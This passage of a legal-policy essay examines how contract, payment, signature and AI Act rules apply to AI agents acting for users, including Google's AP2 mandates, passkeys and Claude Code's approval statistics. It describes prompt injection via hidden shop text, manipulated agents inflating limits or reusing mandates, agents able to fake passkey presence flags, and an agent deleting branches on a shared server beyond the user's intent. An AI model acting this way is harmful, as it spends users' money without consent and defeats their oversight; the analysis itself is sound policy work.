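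Mistakes by software raise a further problem, because a mistake is a false belief that somebody must hold. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed, because the programs did only what their code determined. No programmer decided anything about the lamps, so it would make more sense for a court to start from the user's belief that she was buying one lamp. Her written instruction would be good evidence of that belief, provided the agent could not have altered the record.

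If the contract stands, she can try to recover her loss from the company that supplied the agent. The uniform act gives her no claim against that company, and the company's terms may limit its liability. In practice, the shop's returns policy may matter more than any of these rules.

A European consumer whose agent orders lamps by mistake has an easier remedy. She can cancel within the 14-day cooling-off period without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter who made the mistake, though she will usually have to pay for the return. She would not have this right if the agent had bought 100 tickets for a concert on a fixed date, because EU law excludes them.

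She may also be able to argue that she never owed anything. Under Article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, an online buyer must explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, typically by pressing a button that states it. If the trader does not arrange this, the consumer is not bound. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds it unclear whether an agent can give that acknowledgement or whether the human must confirm separately. If agents cannot, the woman would not be bound to buy even one lamp, and European shops would take a risk on every order from an agent. Many agents will not use a button, because they exchange structured messages directly with the shop's system. Busch asks whether the law should require an equivalent in those messages, such as a withdrawal function that software can call.

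Existing EU consumer law gives little guidance on how to divide the loss among the consumer, the agent's supplier and the trader when an agent told to buy one lamp orders 100. Under Article 22 of the European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, the order would not bind the consumer, because nobody could reasonably expect that instruction to lead to the purchase of 100 lamps. The shop would already have delivered the goods, but it might be able to claim from the supplier, because the model rules also cover suppliers' liability to third parties.

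Tang's objection about fairness to traders is strong here, because the shop received a normal order and could not see the instruction behind it. Still, it would be reasonable for the supplier to pay in the end, because the supplier is better placed than the consumer or the shop to prevent such errors and insure against them. The rule is harder to apply when the instruction is vague. If the woman had asked for "enough lamps for the office", 100 might be a poor choice but not an unreasonable one.

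Businesses could settle the question in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, offer draft clauses, which the institute has not yet adopted. One clause defines an "unexpected outcome", and the parties can choose among three versions:

- The action goes beyond the limits in the contract between the parties. If their contract allows orders of up to 200 lamps, the order for 100 is not unexpected.
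- The parties could not reasonably have expected the action. The answer then depends on facts such as the size of the buyer's earlier orders.
- The action departs from the limits or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. If the buyer had set the quantity to one, the order is unexpected even if the seller could not see the setting.

A separate clause determines the consequences of an unexpected outcome. In its simplest version, the buyer is not bound by that outcome. Other versions require prompt notice, and one makes the buyer keep the lamps if the notice is late. A seller has good reason to avoid combining the third definition with the simplest clause, since a secret setting on the buyer's side could then undo a sale long after delivery. The notice requirement seems the fairest addition, because it stops a buyer from waiting to see whether lamp prices rise before calling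 the order a mistake.

The order might also result from manipulation, such as hidden text on the shop's page telling agents to buy 100. Busch points out that the EU's rules on manipulative design were written to protect people from exploitation of their biases. The European Commission proposed a broader ban in its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban would cover any online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Hidden text might fall under the last part, since it changes what the consumer buys without her seeing it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, include the proposal's effect on AI agents among the points still to be examined.

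### Three lists of exceptions

The laws that allowed electronic contracts in commerce also listed matters they did not cover. The table compares section 103 of E-SIGN and section 3 of the uniform act with Article 9(2) of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000.

| Matter | E-SIGN | Uniform act | E-Commerce Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and inheritance | Wills, codicils (additions to wills) and trusts created by will | The same | Contracts under succession law |
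| Family | Adoption, divorce and other family law | Not listed | Contracts under family law |
| Land | Not listed | Not listed | Contracts creating or transferring rights in land, except rentals |
| Courts and officials | Court orders, notices and filings | Not listed | Contracts that by law require a court, a public authority or a profession exercising public authority |
| Guarantees | Not listed | Not listed | Guarantees and collateral from people acting outside their trade or profession |
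| Notices to individuals | Utility cut-offs; foreclosure or eviction from a main home; loss of health or life insurance; recalls of dangerous products | Not listed | Not listed |
| Dangerous goods | Papers that must accompany them | Not listed | Not listed |
| Commercial instruments | Most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including cheques | Most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including cheques | Not listed |

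None of the three lists bans electronic documents. The two American statutes leave a listed matter to whatever other law governs it, and that law may accept electronic documents. The European directive lets member states make exceptions for the listed contracts but does not require them to.

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws considered a longer list of exclusions and rejected it. A task force had examined ordinary trusts, powers of attorney, land sales and consumer protection laws. The drafters found that no special feature of land contracts required paper between buyer and seller. Only the public registries required paper, and California and Illinois were just experimenting with electronic filing at the time. Powers of attorney generally had no formal requirements to preserve.

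Consumer laws were more difficult for the drafters. Some require a buyer to sign or initial a particular term separately, so that a seller cannot hide it from her. The drafters kept these requirements but allowed electronic initials. This made sense when a person had to click beside each term, but an AI agent could probably supply all the initials in a second. The contract would then comply with the rule even if nobody had noticed the term.

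### Why these matters were left out

Some of the listed acts, such as private guarantees, require as much caution as wills and marriages. A mother who guarantees her son's business loan usually receives nothing in return, may sign under family pressure, and can lose her house years later.

The notices protect people who receive documents rather than people who make them. A family that overlooks an email about eviction may lose its home, and in 2000 many households did not use email. An AI agent that reads every message might now notice a foreclosure warning sooner than its owner would open a mailed one. The warning is useful only if the agent passes it on and the owner reads it, so it would be reasonable to require proof that a person has seen these notices.

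Cheques and promissory notes were excluded for a technical reason, unrelated to whether a human should decide to pay. Whoever holds the paper can usually claim the money, and according to the uniform act's drafters, nobody had yet developed a unique electronic token that a person could possess in the same way.

The uniform act's drafters considered even its exclusion of wills largely a clarification, more than a safeguard, because the act covers only transactions between two or more people and a will is normally the act of one. The lists of excluded acts are therefore weak evidence of a shared view about which acts need a human being, although inheritance and family matters recur for reasons beyond the wording of any one statute.

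### What has since become electronic

Many of the matters those laws leave out have moved online under separate laws. Some American states accept electronic wills, Utah issues marriage licences online, and many counties record deeds electronically. Federal courts have generally required lawyers to file electronically since 2018. The Environmental Protection Agency opened an electronic system for tracking hazardous waste shipments the same year. A 2022 revision of the Uniform Commercial Code, which many states have adopted, includes rules for controlling a unique electronic record. In the EU, founders can form certain companies online with a notary on a video call.

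Countries differ on when a guarantee can be made electronically. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal enforced a commercial guarantee contained in a chain of emails that ended with a typed first name. German law still requires paper for a private person's guarantee, but merchants can give one in any form.

For most of these changes, a court or agency first built a system that identifies users and keeps documents safe, and the law then accepted documents sent through that system rather than by ordinary email. Such a system can serve the evidentiary function of paper. It serves the cautionary function only if its designers include a step that makes the user pause, and a filing portal built for speed probably has no such step.

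### Limits on the medium do not limit delegation

All three lists determine whether a document may be electronic, not who or what may prepare it, decide on it or send it. A landlord's AI agent could choose which tenants to evict, write the notices and order a printing company to post them. The notices would be on paper, so E-SIGN's exception would not prevent this. A German land sale is on the European list, yet the seller may send a human representative to the notary.

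The lists also omit acts that are dangerous to delegate. An agent can sell all its user's shares electronically, which the user may regret more than a badly worded court filing. By contrast, the American rule that an agent may make gifts only if the principal expressly grants that power addresses delegation, and it applies equally to paper and electronic gifts.

Paper requirements still hinder AI agents somewhat, because someone has to print, sign and post each document. If landlords could serve eviction notices by email, an agent could send 10,000 in a morning for almost nothing. A legislature could allow email and still require a named person to approve each notice.

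### Signatures under one person's control

EU law on electronic signatures comes closer to restricting delegation. Under the eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. An ordinary electronic signature can also be valid, but it is not automatically equivalent to a handwritten one. The digital identity wallets that member states are introducing are meant to offer qualified signatures free for private use.

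To obtain a qualified signature, a person first proves her identity to a supervised provider, which issues a certificate linking her to the signature. A certified device then creates the signature with a secret key. The device may be a card in her possession or secure equipment that the provider runs for her. The signature must:

- be uniquely linked to the signatory and able to identify her
- reveal any later change to the document
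- come from a key that she can, with a high level of confidence, use under her sole control

The regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, so an AI agent cannot be one. An agent can still draft a contract, upload it to a signing service and request a signature. The service asks the user to approve the signature, for example with a code and her fingerprint on a phone. The signature is hers if no one else can give that approval, because she then keeps sole control of the signing.

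If she gives the agent her code and access to the phone, the resulting signature may no longer legally count as a qualified signature. Software that checks it would still report it as valid, because the key and certificate are genuine. The better view is that she has given up the control on which the signature's special status depends. But one could argue that the regulation requires only a system that makes sole control possible, whatever the user then does with her code.

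A 2010 ruling by Germany's Bundesgerichtshof, which predates the regulation, supports a similar result for court filings. The court held that a filing fails the signature requirement if someone else uses the lawyer's card to apply the lawyer's qualified signature and the lawyer has not checked and adopted the text. A signature that an agent applies while its user is asleep would fail that test too. But the user might not be able to rely on the defect against a business that trusted the signature, since she handed over the code herself.

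Companies can also use an electronic seal, which shows that a document came from a particular organisation and that nobody has changed it since. The organisation must keep the key under its control, but no individual needs sole control of it, so a company can let software seal thousands of invoices. A seal does not have the general legal effect of a handwritten signature. A company could let its agent seal routine documents and reserve qualified signatures for those that a named person has to approve.

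A signatory can have sole control without reading what she signs. Under the regulation, the certified device must not prevent her from seeing the document before she signs, but she doesn't have to look at it. Some services let a user approve a batch of documents with a single code.

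## Payments that need the payer's own approval

EU law requires more for an online payment than for a qualified electronic signature. The payer's bank must make her aware of the amount and the payee, and she must then prove that she is there to approve them. Software checks this proof in a few seconds, without a witness or notary, so the presence requirement is very light. It is probably also the one people encounter most often.

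### Two factors, one amount and one payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) calls this check strong customer authentication. It applies when a payer initiates an electronic payment, and Freshfields (2026), a law firm, notes that UK rules also require it. The payer must supply at least two of three elements:

- knowledge, such as a PIN
- possession, such as her phone or bank card
- inherence, such as her fingerprint or face

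The elements must be independent, so that learning the PIN does not also give a thief the phone. For an online payment, the approval must also generate a code that works for only one amount and one payee. If the payer approves €80 for a shoe shop and malware changes the payee, or the shop raises the total to €90, the code is no longer valid. The code ties the approval to one payment, just as a hash can tie a director's approval to one text of a contract.

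The two elements identify the payer, the code leaves evidence of what she approved, and the screen with the price gives her a moment to reconsider. The check works well against a thief who has her card number but not her phone, but much less well against a con artist who persuades her to approve the payment herself. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) cites European reports that fraudsters increasingly use the second method.

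Banks may skip the check for some payments, such as many under €30 and those to payees the customer has put on a trusted list. These payments still need the customer's consent. The law firm Ashurst explains that under PSD2 a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her payment provider. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, but the payer usually bears the loss from an authorised one that she regrets.

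### A price that nobody knows yet

Suppose a user tells her AI agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". When she gives this instruction, the final price is not yet known and the shop may not be either. When the agent finds both, she may be asleep. The law requires her to approve the exact amount, so her earlier instruction is not enough.

A payer could give an AI agent her PIN and control of her phone. The payment would probably go through, but one program would hold both, so they would no longer protect her independently. If the agent misused them, her bank could accuse her of gross negligence and refuse a refund.

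PSD2 already allows some payments whose final price is unknown. At a petrol pump or a hotel, a customer can approve a block on an exact sum, and the business later charges what she owes. She can also list a business as a trusted payee, and the bank may then let later payments to it through without a check. Both solutions require her to name the business in advance, but many people use an agent to look for the cheapest shop.

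Another possible route is the merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), in which a business collects money under a standing agreement, as an electricity company does for a bill that varies. The customer passes the check when she sets up the agreement and does not have to be present again. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase would not qualify under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation. A customer who asks for a purchase has triggered the payment herself, and she has given her mandate to the agent, while the regulation's definition requires one given to the payee. The regulation would also waive the check only for payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer". A shop can label the payment differently in the card system, but this does not change the payment's legal nature.

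Berryman is a payments practitioner, so his reading isn't binding, but it seems right because any looser one would let a shop avoid the check on every online sale by having software press the button. The remaining option is a separate standing mandate for each shop, which suits a weekly grocery order but is useless for comparing prices between shops.

### Regulators and banks in late 2026

The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament still has to vote. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban expected that firms would have to comply in the first half of 2028 if the regulation was published by the end of 2026. They list new technical standards on authentication as due 12 months after the regulation enters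 into force, and those standards would be a natural place for rules on agents. Until then, PSD2 applies to agents as it does to everyone else.

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, expects users to limit their agents by amount and means of payment, and its *Agentic Payments* (2026) compares such limits to a direct debit mandate. The comparison makes agents look somewhat safer than they are. A mandate for an agent may cover many payees, whereas a direct debit names only one. Under the main European scheme, a consumer can also reclaim a direct debit payment within eight weeks without giving a reason, but a mandate for an agent does not come with that right.

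The British government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents (Ashfords, *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, then announced a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In its November guidance, the FCA left firms to decide whether accepting an agent's payment instructions is appropriate at all, and said they should work out how to recognise an agent and what its user has allowed (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

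Royal Bank of Canada blocks other companies' AI agents from logging in to its online banking because of the fraud risk (PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026)). Demand may make that position hard to keep. The Bundesbank still described the market share of agent payments as small in September, but Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, relays Meta's figures of 10 million American downloads in 40 days and an average purchase of more than $200 for its agent Muse. The download figure doesn't show how many people buy things through Muse, however, and Meta has an interest in publicising it.

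### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. It sets out technical rules for proving to shops and payment companies what a user allowed her agent to buy. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Eco, and Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible and every AI agent as a potential attacker. The agent therefore may not collect the user's approval. The user instead gives it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by predictable code with no language model in it.

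The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Each can be open, setting limits for a later purchase, or closed, approving one final purchase.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and shops | The user | The shop |
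| Open payment | Limits such as a maximum amount, payees, cards and dates | The user | The company that supplies the card details, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed checkout | The final basket, already signed by the shop | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and card, with a hash of the basket | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same companies as for the open payment mandate |

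If the user is present, the purchase uses only closed mandates. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the trusted surface shows her the basket and the payment. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the surface signs both closed mandates. The hash of the basket appears in both, so nobody can use the payment for other goods. Her bank can still require its own check. This version fits European law fairly well, because she approves a known amount for a known payee.

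If the payer will be absent at the time of purchase, the agent first repeats back what it thinks she wants. She then approves open mandates on the trusted surface. These contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them. When the agent later finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop checks the basket against her limits on goods, and the payment companies check the payment against her spending limits. If it is unclear whether the purchase is within a limit, the shop can refuse it and ask her to approve the final purchase herself.

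This is much better than handing over a PIN. The shop would have to reject the order for 100 lamps from a user who wanted one, because it would see a quantity limit of one. It also could not claim that it was unable to see the buyer's instruction.

The protocol lets the user sign with her own key, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign for her after its trusted surface has recorded her approval. The documentation's sample mandates use a provider's key. A provider's signature proves only that the provider vouches for her approval. If she later disputes a purchase with the provider, the main evidence against her will come from the provider itself.

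The agent writes the limits that the payer approves. If she asked for a maximum of $200, a manipulated agent could propose $2,000, and the trusted surface would display that figure as proposed. She would have to notice the error herself, though a price on a short screen is much easier to notice than a clause in a software licence.

### A purchase that obeys every limit

The documentation gives an example of an open mandate, valid for one hour, to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200. The agent buys them for $199. Suppose a user gives a similar mandate on Monday 7 December but lets it run until the end of Friday, hoping the price will drop below her limit.

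| Limit | What she approved on Monday | What the agent buys on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of gold sneakers, size 9 | One pair of gold sneakers, size 9 |
| Shop | One named shop | The same shop |
| Price | At most $200 | $199 |
| Expiry | Midnight on Friday | 4 p.m. on Friday |

Every check succeeds and the shop ships the sneakers. But she wanted them for a wedding on Saturday, and standard delivery takes three days.

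If she had been present, the basket would have shown her the delivery terms, and she might have noticed them. Version 0.2 defines limits on items, shops, amounts, cards, payment companies, payment dates and repetition, but not on delivery. Developers can easily add a delivery limit, but she would still have had to think of delivery on Monday. Another user will have a different problem, such as a final sale or a sister who gave her the same sneakers on Wednesday. A good agent that knew about the wedding would probably have noticed the problem, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

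Her bank will most likely treat the payment as authorised and refuse a refund, because she approved the limits and the agent kept to them. The result would be the same if hidden text on the shop's page had caused the agent to buy at $199 when it could have waited for a discount. The protocol's designers concede that an agent may choose badly, but argue that the limits keep the worst case "strictly bounded".

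The $200 limit holds for one purchase but is less reliable across several. A manipulated agent could try to use the same open mandate twice and spend $398. The protocol forbids this, but the binding duty falls on the shopping agent, the least trusted participant, while payment companies *may* reject duplicates but don't have to. A bank that wants to enforce the limit across purchases should track the mandate's use itself.

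### What a passkey checks

An approval on a trusted surface is only as good as its test that the user is there. A passkey is one common way to run that test. It replaces a password with a pair of linked keys and works as follows:

1. At registration, the user's device creates the two keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the bank.
2. When the bank needs an approval, it sends a fresh random number.
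3. The device asks her for a touch, a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
4. It signs the random number with the private key and adds two markers. "User present" means that somebody responded, and "user verified" means that the device also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

Because the number is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old approval. The device also ties each passkey to one website, so a fake bank site cannot collect an approval for the real one. Both measures protect strongly against a remote thief.

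These markers are weaker against someone nearby, such as a partner who knows the phone's PIN and can usually pass as the verified user. They also depend on the device setting them correctly. Developers test websites with simulated devices that set both markers when nobody is there, and an agent with full control of a computer might do the same. A bank can ask for proof of what kind of device holds the key, but many passkeys that sync between devices do not provide it.

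An ordinary passkey signature covers a random number but not the price, so the bank has to match that number to the payment in its own records and trust that the screen showed the right amount. Some browsers offer a version for payments that shows the shop and the amount in a separate window and includes both in the signed data, which suits the European rule better.

None of these checks shows whether the payer understands what she is approving. Like a witness to a will, a passkey confirms only that someone performed the act, in this case a gesture that people also use many times a day to unlock their phones. A user can approve a payment while watching television, or while a caller claiming to be from her bank tells her what to press. A German notary would ask what the payment was for. An approval screen cannot easily do that, but for a large mandate it could require her to type the maximum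 amount herself, which she can hardly do without noticing it.

### Tying the agent to a verified person

A passkey shows that the same device is being used again, but it doesn't identify the device's owner. A bank knows its customer's name because it checked her identity when she opened the account. A shop dealing with an agent for the first time has made no such check. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes a lawyer who asks whether a payment firm should check the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority. It makes sense to check both, and several projects try to connect them.

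The EU's digital identity wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets the owner share only what is needed, such as her age but not her address. Every member state must offer one by the end of 2026, and banks must accept the wallets for strong authentication about a year later. The Quantum Space's *EUDI Wallet Payments* (2026) describes SCARLET, an initiative to bring the wallets into payments. SCARLET is meant to address liability, compatibility between systems and banks' readiness, which are evidently still unresolved.

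A wallet could fix the weak point in Google's design, although it does not give an agent any authority. If the user signed her open mandate with a key in her wallet, the limits would be linked to a name that a government had verified, and nobody would have to rely on the agent provider's account of what she approved. This would work only if the agent had no access to the wallet.

Proof, an American company that began as the online notarisation firm Notarize, sells a private alternative. Its founder, Pat Kinsel, announced an open protocol called x401 in *The Identity Infrastructure for the Internet* (2026). The protocol lets a website require proof of the person behind an agent before granting access. The agent presents a credential that identifies its user and authorises an action, within a scope that the user sets and can revoke. The first product to use x401 was Proof's digital ID, which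 the user unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan.

Kinsel claims more for the system than its design supports. He says the identity check meets one of the US government's highest levels of assurance, but that level is the middle of three, and the top one requires a trained person to attend the check. He lists OpenAI and Visa among the firms that collaborated on x401, but helping to write a protocol does not commit a company to using it. He also predicts that "real estate wire fraud disappears". In a common form of that fraud, a criminal emails a home buyer false account details and she sends the deposit herself. Verifying her identity would not stop this, though verifying the account holder's would help.

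The company's move from notarisation to credentials also changes what it checks. An online notary sees the signer at every signing and asks whether she is willing. Proof verifies a credential holder's identity when it issues the ID, and her agent can then act within the ID's scope without anyone asking her again. That is enough for buying socks, but Kinsel's examples also include withdrawals from retirement savings, where pressure from a relative is as real a danger as an impostor.

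### Deciding on limits instead of purchases

A well-made mandate preserves most of what strong authentication provides. It can identify the payer at least as well if she signs with her own key. It is better evidence than an ordinary card record because it links the shop's final basket to the buyer's instructions. It also enforces limits before the money moves, whereas the law on human agents mostly works afterwards.

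Approving purchases in advance weakens the cautionary function, because the user deliberates about a range of possible purchases, often days earlier. This matters little for groceries, which few people think hard about at the checkout. It matters more for a flight or a sofa, because people often notice a wrong date or a delivery charge on the final page. Deciding early also has advantages. A person who sets a $200 limit in advance may choose more wisely than she would with a countdown clock on the screen, and a shop cannot talk her agent into an extended warranty that is not on the list.

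Repetition makes payers even less cautious. Under AP2, one approval can cover monthly payments for a year, and a user who finds approval requests annoying can set her limits so high that she never sees another one.

Shops have little reason to ask the payer to approve a large or unusual purchase, because she may decide not to buy. Her bank has more reason to ask, because it deals with the complaint, but it may see what an agent spent without seeing what she authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a conference in November (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way to give that information to banks and others in the card system, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A bank that had it could easily query a sixth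 pair of sneakers in a week, but it could not know that the first pair would arrive too late for the wedding.

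## Human approval of what an AI system does

Lawmakers wrote most of the older formalities for people acting on their own behalf, and AI agents have to fit into them. A few newer rules apply specifically to machines and require a person to approve what a machine has concluded or is about to do. The strictest is in the EU's AI Act, which also specifies how many people must approve.

### Two people for one match

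Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Companies can mostly decide for themselves how many people do this and what they check.

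Paragraph 5 sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies someone without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. If a football club lawfully uses such a system and it flags a visitor as a banned fan, the guard at the screen cannot turn him away until a second trained person has also checked the match. Both must be "natural persons", so an AI system cannot do either check.

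In the Act's preamble, *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases the rule on the serious consequences a wrong match can have for the person identified. To keep the burden low, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to log their checks automatically.

The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, required two people to verify the match. The member states' negotiating text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), required them to do so separately and required the logs to identify them. The wording on competence and training came later.

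The Council's text also contained an exception that the final Act kept. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception can remove the check where mistakes do the most harm. Police looking for an armed suspect may have no time to find a second reviewer, but that would justify an exception for emergencies, and this one is not limited to them. Other parts of the Act restrict police use of these systems, for example by requiring prior authorisation for many searches.

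The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company that leaves an old system unchanged may therefore never need the two people.

### Watching an act and judging a result

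Witnessing an English will is easier than confirming that two images show the same person. Almost anyone paying attention can confirm that a person signed, but people comparing images can be wrong even when they are honest and careful. The two witnesses to a will must watch the signing together, whereas the two reviewers of a match must work separately, presumably so that one does not simply follow the other.

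Training may help less than the Act assumes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which Australian passport staff compared photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else, and in a further test they did no better than students.

If two such officers made mistakes independently, both would accept a wrong match about 2 per cent of the time (0.14 × 0.14). But a blurred picture or a close resemblance tends to mislead everyone, so the true figure would be between 2 and 14 per cent. It could even exceed 14 per cent, because the software searches a whole database for the most similar face, which makes its wrong matches unusually convincing.

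Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after face recognition software wrongly linked him to a shop theft. A security consultant seemed to confirm the match by picking him out of a set of photographs, but the consultant had only seen the theft on the shop's video, the same poor footage the software had used. A second opinion is more useful when it draws on different evidence, such as where the person was that day, but the AI Act doesn't require the reviewers to look for any.

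People also tend to trust a machine's answer more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to follow the aid's instruction when other information contradicted it. Training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still overlooked problems the aid failed to report. The experiment suggests that a second person adds little if both start from the machine's answer, but it did not test separate reviews because the pairs worked together.

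### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers many more decisions and requires less. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Typical examples are a refused loan and a rejected job application. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists Article 22 among the rules that apply to an agent that screens CVs.

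The right has wide exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side of the story, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. A human may therefore get involved only after the decision is made, and only if the person asks.

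A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "accept" on every result. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, so a bank clerk who nearly always follows the score does not make it a human decision.

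Reviewing cases on request is a sensible use of reviewers' attention. People complain about decisions that look wrong to them, so the few cases under review probably contain more errors than average. But this misses some kinds of error, because nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, and a rejected applicant may not suspect a mistake.

### What agents ask before they act

Neither rule gives much protection to someone who uses an AI agent to shop or write software. Article 22 protects the people a decision is about, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that many agents do not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The paper also argues that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because people use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. For most agents, the developer decides when they ask for approval.

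OpenAI's safety documentation for Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, describes a model trained to ask its user before finishing a purchase or sending an email. It was supposed to refuse some sensitive tasks, such as bank transfers. If the model fails to recognise that an action is important, it may not ask.

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, started with a more mechanical rule. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that by default the agent needed approval for every file change and every command. This included deletions, some of which a user might well want to stop. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from Anthropic's internal log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a software project). The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant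 only those on their own machine.

If an AI system asks for approval of every action, the user can catch such a deletion only by reading the request. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, most of them about harmless commands.

### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93 per cent. These rates are consistent with careful review, since a careful user would approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 were harmless. The company also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before it starts a task. Users evidently read some of what they are shown, although many of those rejections may occur because the user prefers a different approach, not because they spotted a danger.

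*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. This is a reasonable way to supervise a program whose mistakes can be undone, but it cannot stop a payment that leaves the account before anyone interrupts.

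Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

The company then tested how well people review the requests they do see. It had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Each session included one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

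These results favour a product that Anthropic sells. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. Still, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is very large, and the decline over a session is to be expected from people who have just approved fifty harmless commands.

The figures also show that a second check can add little. The automated reviewer alone stopped 937 of 1,053 commands, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943. The testers were less likely to stop commands that the automated reviewer missed (5 per cent) than commands it caught (about 15 per cent).

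Anthropic responded by asking people for approval less often. In March 2026 it introduced "auto mode", in which the automated reviewer allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In August it made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent cannot take some actions in this mode, such as sending secrets to an outside server, so a user who wants one must leave the mode or run the command personally.

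Data from real use also seem to support the change, though less firmly than the experiment. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

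### False reassurance and misplaced blame

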